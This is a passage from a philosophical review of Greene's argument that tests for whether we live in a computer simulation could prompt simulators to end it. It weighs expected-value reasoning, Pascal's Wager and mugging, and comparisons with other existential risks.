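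Bostrom says that critics like Vazza who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*, and explained their objection in the essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They think simulators need only give a limited number of people coherent experiences. Vazza had argued that simulating people who share a world and run experiments requires a consistent model of that world, which soon becomes as demanding as his low-resolution simulation of Earth. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it.

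Vazza's point has some force, because Bostrom himself made an exception for devices, such as computer chips, that use unseen microscopic processes to produce results we can check. The more such devices we build, the more the simulators must calculate or convincingly fake, but nobody has worked out how much computation that would take. In a Mastodon reply to the commentary, Vazza (2026) said that he stood by his paper and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. He accepts that his argument does not apply to simulators whose universe has different physical laws, or to a simulation of a single mind.

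None of these authors notes that the best reply to Vazza makes the cosmic-ray test less likely to find anything. A grid fine enough to satisfy the cosmic-ray bound would have about 10,000 times finer detail than the coarse simulation of Earth that Vazza considers infeasible. If the simulators' physics resembles ours, they probably could not run the kind of simulation that Beane and colleagues know how to detect. They could perhaps run one that generates observations as needed, as that reply proposes, but such a simulation need not contain a grid.

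In the second paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues start from results in mathematical logic such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They conclude that no set of algorithms can capture all of physical reality, and that we can reach some of it only through "non-algorithmic understanding". Since simulations run on algorithms, they infer that the universe cannot be a simulation.

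The essay *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* objects that limits on what a procedure can decide do not limit what a computer can run. For example, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but a computer can still run the program step by step. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) criticises the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding as closer to theology or poetry than to physics. *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, a sympathetic letter in the journal that published the paper, also asks for this idea to be clarified so that it does not seem centred on human beings.

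Greene's distinction damages this argument even more than it damages Vazza's. Everything humanity has measured is a finite list of readings, and a program can produce any finite list. The argument could still succeed if human minds did something no algorithm can do, but then it would amount to rejecting an assumption that Bostrom states at the outset, that a mind can run on a computer.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute took a more neutral approach. Using a theorem about programs that can refer to their own code, he proved that a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer. The blog post *Debunking Simulation Hypothesis* (2025) welcomes his work as common sense and credits him with the first mathematically precise account of what it means to simulate a universe, but Wolpert did not refute the hypothesis, despite the post's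 title.

### What the doubts do to Greene's argument

Neither paper rules out a simulation of our observations, so some chance of a discovery remains. That chance is small for the cosmic-ray test, because the simulators would have to use a grid with a spacing close to the present bound and leave the result uncorrected. Physicists would then have to find a simulation more believable than new physics. Each of these conditions lowers P(D), the probability of a discovery in the net-value formula, which reduces both the benefit and the danger.

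An experiment may be less worth the risk if it can provide only evidence short of proof that we are simulated. People who are 83 per cent sure have gained less than people who know, but the simulators would react to what people did, however sure they were.

A low P(D) makes Greene's scientific-conduct premise easier to satisfy. Suppose again, with the same invented inputs, that there is a one-third chance that we are simulated and a one-in-ten chance of termination after a discovery. The risk that the test leads to termination then stays below his .001 per cent threshold if the test would expose fewer than about three simulations in 10,000. That figure is believable for the cosmic-ray test, because the simulators would have to get a lot wrong for it to expose them.

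The experiment's ordinary scientific value, B, does not depend on P(D). A map of the highest-energy cosmic rays would help show whether space is the same in every direction, which physicists would want to know even if nobody had suggested we live in a simulation.

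## Small probabilities, huge losses and other existential-risk arguments

A probe that will almost certainly find nothing may still not be worth running if termination would be bad enough. Many people distrust arguments of this form. Greene reports that the most common objection he hears is that he has reinvented Pascal's Wager. In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because, however small the chance that God exists, the possible infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires.

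### Pascal's Wager

Greene agrees that his argument and Pascal's Wager both concern how a creator might respond to what we do, but he thinks the resemblance ends there. He argues that the usual objections to the Wager don't apply to his own argument. Some critics assign God's existence zero probability, but anyone equally sure that we aren't in a simulation has no reason to run a probe. Others say that infinite value makes no sense, or that it makes Pascal's argument invalid. For instance, if any chance of an infinite reward is infinitely valuable, then tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as believing. Greene avoids these problems because the loss he fears is enormous but finite.

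Another objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods might exist, or that God might not reward people who believe for gain. Greene thinks this objection is powerful only because Pascal's stakes are infinite. If a rival possibility also offers an infinite reward, Pascal must give it a probability of exactly zero or his argument fails. With finite stakes, a rival possibility counts only in proportion to its probability.

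Greene adds that his hypothesis is specific, since it describes an ancestor simulation programmed to end after certain events. He also thinks the simulation argument provides some evidence for it, based on everyday beliefs about how our civilisation will develop. The remaining dispute is an ordinary one about probabilities and values.

This is a good answer to the charge that Greene has copied Pascal, but the evidence supports only part of his hypothesis. Beliefs about future technology bear on whether we are simulated, but have little bearing on what simulators would do after a discovery. A more specific hypothesis is also less probable, because more things have to be true. And a rival possibility can still cancel Greene's if it is about as likely and its stakes are as high.

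### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions even when the stakes are finite. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and says that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will repay him tomorrow in happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise he made. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion and assures him that no infinite values are involved. The expected return is 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet. Bostrom credits the name of the problem to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

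A later dialogue, *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the fate of humanity. This is closer to Greene's argument, which also relies on how much we could lose.

Greene's argument differs from Pascal's mugging in two ways. The mugger can promise more whenever Pascal doubts him, but the loss in Greene's argument is limited to our world and its future. Greene also doesn't consider his probabilities tiny, since he starts from a chance of about one in three that we are simulated. The chance that a particular experiment leads to termination may still be tiny, because the experiment first has to discover something.

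Even then, a general policy of ignoring such unlikely dangers would be hard to justify. The chance of a fatal crash on a short drive is far below Greene's threshold of .001 per cent, yet people sensibly wear seatbelts. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues more generally that dismissing long shots also tends to undermine the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

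In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of handling such cases has a drawback. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an improvement. You make 50,000 trades and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

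Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts every trade, giving up any sure thing for even a tiny chance of a large enough reward. A timid theory refuses some trade, however much larger the reward and however slight the extra risk. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice arises for losses, where a reckless person would accept a large certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one.

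The simplest timid policy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider a refined version of this policy and find that it gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold counts as no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The policy also doesn't rule out long shots, since with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough reward still beats any sure thing.

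Recklessness also has a problem. With a few weak assumptions, it implies that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any certain finite reward, which is the reasoning behind Pascal's Wager. Greene mentions that simulators might upload us to paradise when our simulation ends, but he compares this idea to "speculative theology" and sets it aside until there is evidence for it. A reckless reasoner could not set it aside if there were any chance that the paradise was endless.

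Greene can avoid recklessness by saying that the termination risk, like the risk of a car crash, is large enough to matter on any sensible view. His scientific-conduct premise even allows experiments whose danger is "exceedingly improbable". But then he has to show that the danger from a given probe is more probable than that, and the size of the loss alone can't show this.

### The danger of not looking

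Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also argue that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any act that might be catastrophic, cannot settle whether to probe. If their other objections leave some small possibility that probing would lead to disaster, the principle forbids probing. But simulators might instead end worlds that seem unlikely ever to discover that they are simulated, perhaps because the simulators want to learn about their own situation. The principle would therefore forbid not probing as well.

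Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, answer the mugging in the same way. If the mugger might reward Pascal for giving up his wallet, some other stranger in the alley might reward him for keeping it. The mugger draws attention only to the first possibility, but Pascal has no reason to think it more likely than the second, so he can disregard both. Hiller and Hasan would disregard a small chance only when the opposite choice carries a matching one. Driving a car has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the harm still counts.

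Greene's argument survives the symmetry objection if simulators are more likely to end a simulation because of a discovery than for lack of one. The net value of a probe, B + P(D) × [K − (q − r) × L], depends heavily on the difference between q, the chance of termination after a discovery, and r, the chance of termination for lack of one. Suppose the experiment's ordinary scientific value B is 1, the value of knowing K is 1,000, the loss from termination L is a billion, and the chance of a discovery P(D) is one in a million. These numbers are invented, as are those that follow for q and r.

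| q − r | Net value of the probe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about −9 |
| 0 | about +1 |
| −0.01 | about +11 |

The probe breaks even when q exceeds r by about one in a thousand, and nobody has evidence precise enough to detect so small a difference. Greene's scientific-conduct premise would probably allow the experiment in all three cases, because the chance that it destroys us can't exceed one in a million, a tenth of the .001 per cent he worries about. The experiment can be ruled out only by the expected-value calculation, which requires knowing the difference between q and r.

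Greene's evidence that q is larger comes from the habits of present-day researchers and programmers. There would also probably be more studies that a discovery would spoil than studies of discovery itself. Suppose 1 per cent of simulators study discovery and would all end a world that failed to make one, while the rest study something else. Then q exceeds r by 0.001 if just over 1 per cent of the rest would end a world after a discovery.

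That is a modest requirement, and the way people run simulations today gives some reason to think q is larger. It doesn't show that the difference is large enough, because simulators who can hide or repair a discovery may almost never end a world over one. People also end simulations that have become dull or that they can learn nothing more from, and this could happen to a world whose inhabitants never discover that they are simulated.

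Greene doubts that anyone can reliably predict posthuman morals from trends in the ethics of medical research, yet he predicts posthumans' research and programming habits from ours. This selectivity was reasonable while he only had to show that termination was possible. Once the calculation includes r, he has to show that one possibility is more likely than another, so the unreliability of predicting posthuman behavior from the present counts against his argument too.

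Greene has a better reply: waiting keeps our options open. If we don't probe this century, people can still probe in the next, but termination would be irreversible. The delay would hurt us only if the simulators were waiting for a discovery and lost patience in the meantime. But waiting helps only if later generations will know more about the simulators' aims, and it is hard to see how they would learn more without first finding the simulators.

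### Other ways the world might end

Other arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, are also arguments for taking improbable disasters seriously. They differ in where their probabilities come from, whether the opposite choice carries a similar risk, and whether evidence could correct the estimate.

Bostrom wrote about simulation shutdown long before Greene. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) places it third in a rough ranking of possible causes of sudden extinction, behind the misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war. Bostrom based its probability on the simulation argument, and he thought it would be dishonest to leave shutdown off the list until somebody refuted that argument. In an email headed *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (Bostrom, 2001), he expected simulators often to end simulations that came to need too much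 computing power, which would happen when the inhabitants became posthuman. Avoiding this kind of shutdown would mean never becoming posthuman, which is also an existential disaster on Bostrom's definition because it is a permanent loss of potential. The need for computing power at least gives any simulator with limited resources a reason to end a simulation, whatever they are studying.

That email was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), Hanson advised people who might be simulated to be entertaining and praiseworthy, to take part in pivotal events, and to keep the famous people around them happy. He reasoned from the human love of stories and games, much as Greene reasons from the human love of research, but his advice seems to favour probes, since few events would be more entertaining than a world discovering its own nature. Hanson and Mark Walker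 also considered the danger on each side in emails from the same discussion (2001). Walker agreed that it might be a problem if too few simulated people believed they were simulated, but said that everything depended on the experimenters' motives. We seem unable to infer those motives from anything we observe.

Greene compares simulation probes to a hypothetical particle-collider experiment that would probably find nothing but might reveal a shocking truth and annihilate the universe. He suspects that people tolerate the probes only because the danger sounds like science fiction. Collider risks differ because physicists can say what would destroy the Earth, such as a small black hole or an unusual form of nuclear matter, and calculate whether it could form. Bostrom finds it more reassuring that cosmic rays naturally collide at far higher energy densities than accelerators reach, though he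 allows that energy density might not be the only thing that matters. Refraining from a collider experiment also carries no matching risk of destruction.

Even this evidence has limits. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a risk estimate is very low, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong may matter more than the estimate itself. If a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really one in 10,000, the total risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate. The same caution applies to anyone who declares probes safe. But it gives no reason to favour Greene's forecast over the opposite one, since either could be wrong.

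Probes have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, but the danger Greene describes comes from people learning what they mean. The closest equivalent would be other civilisations in our universe that had made the discovery without ending the universe. Saad observes that we see no sign of other civilisations, which suggests that few have ever been in a position to trigger a shutdown. He concludes that the universe's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety, so we should raise our estimate of the risk.

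The doomsday argument estimates the probability of extinction from our place in history, treating each of us as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If the total will be 200 billion, half of all people are born this early, but if it will be 200 trillion, only one in 2,000 are. Our early position therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller total over the larger by 1,000, whatever those odds were beforehand. Like the simulation argument, this depends on deciding which observers we should compare ourselves with, and Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to apply it to our actual case. The argument doesn't specify a cause of extinction, so it can't be used to rule out a particular experiment, and evidence about actual dangers can still change the starting odds. Saad notes that, if the argument is right, a promising response would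 be to replace ourselves with digital minds who live good lives in simulations and are too unlike us to count in the sample.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts and at governing itself globally. For example, nuclear weapons might have turned out to be easy to make at home. People can estimate the probability of such a disaster before it happens by studying the history of technology and the physics of particular inventions. Prevention is dangerous too, because the surveillance and world government that would protect us could become permanent tyranny, which Bostrom listed as an existential risk in 2002. A ban on probes would face a smaller version of this problem. If many laboratories can run a probe, the one most confident that it is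 safe will go first, so Greene's warning protects us only if nearly everyone heeds it.

### How much there is to lose

Saad treats shutdown as a neglected risk and does not think we should assume that we can't influence it. But he points out that it weakens the case for prioritising the far future. Even a small, constant annual chance of shutdown makes distant benefits less likely to arrive. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about one in 22,000, and the expected time remaining is about 1,000 years.

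This also affects Greene's argument, because a world that will probably end soon anyway has less to lose from a probe. Suppose L was a billion because we expected a million more years, and a background risk of shutdown cuts that to 1,000 years. If L shrinks in proportion, to a million, the probe's value rises from −9 to about +1, even though q still exceeds r by 0.01. L would not shrink that far, because billions of people alive today would still lose most of their lives. But anyone who bases L on a vast future has to assume that the simulators would otherwise keep the simulation running for a very long time.

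A referee suggested to Greene that termination might be much less bad than the destruction of an unsimulated world, because life would continue elsewhere, perhaps in many similar simulations. Greene answers that life would probably also continue elsewhere if an unsimulated world were destroyed. Many cosmologists think the universe is infinite and contains other beings just like us, and few people would find human extinction acceptable for that reason.

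Saad also considers cases in which shutdown would prevent something worse. If our future held more suffering than any good could outweigh, for instance because we had created vast numbers of miserable digital minds, ending the simulation might be better than letting it continue. L would then be negative, and the chance of termination would count in a probe's favour. He warns that trying to trigger a shutdown too soon could be a grave moral error, even if the evidence suggested that it was the best option. Even people who expect a shutdown to be necessary should usually wait to see whether the problem can be fixed.
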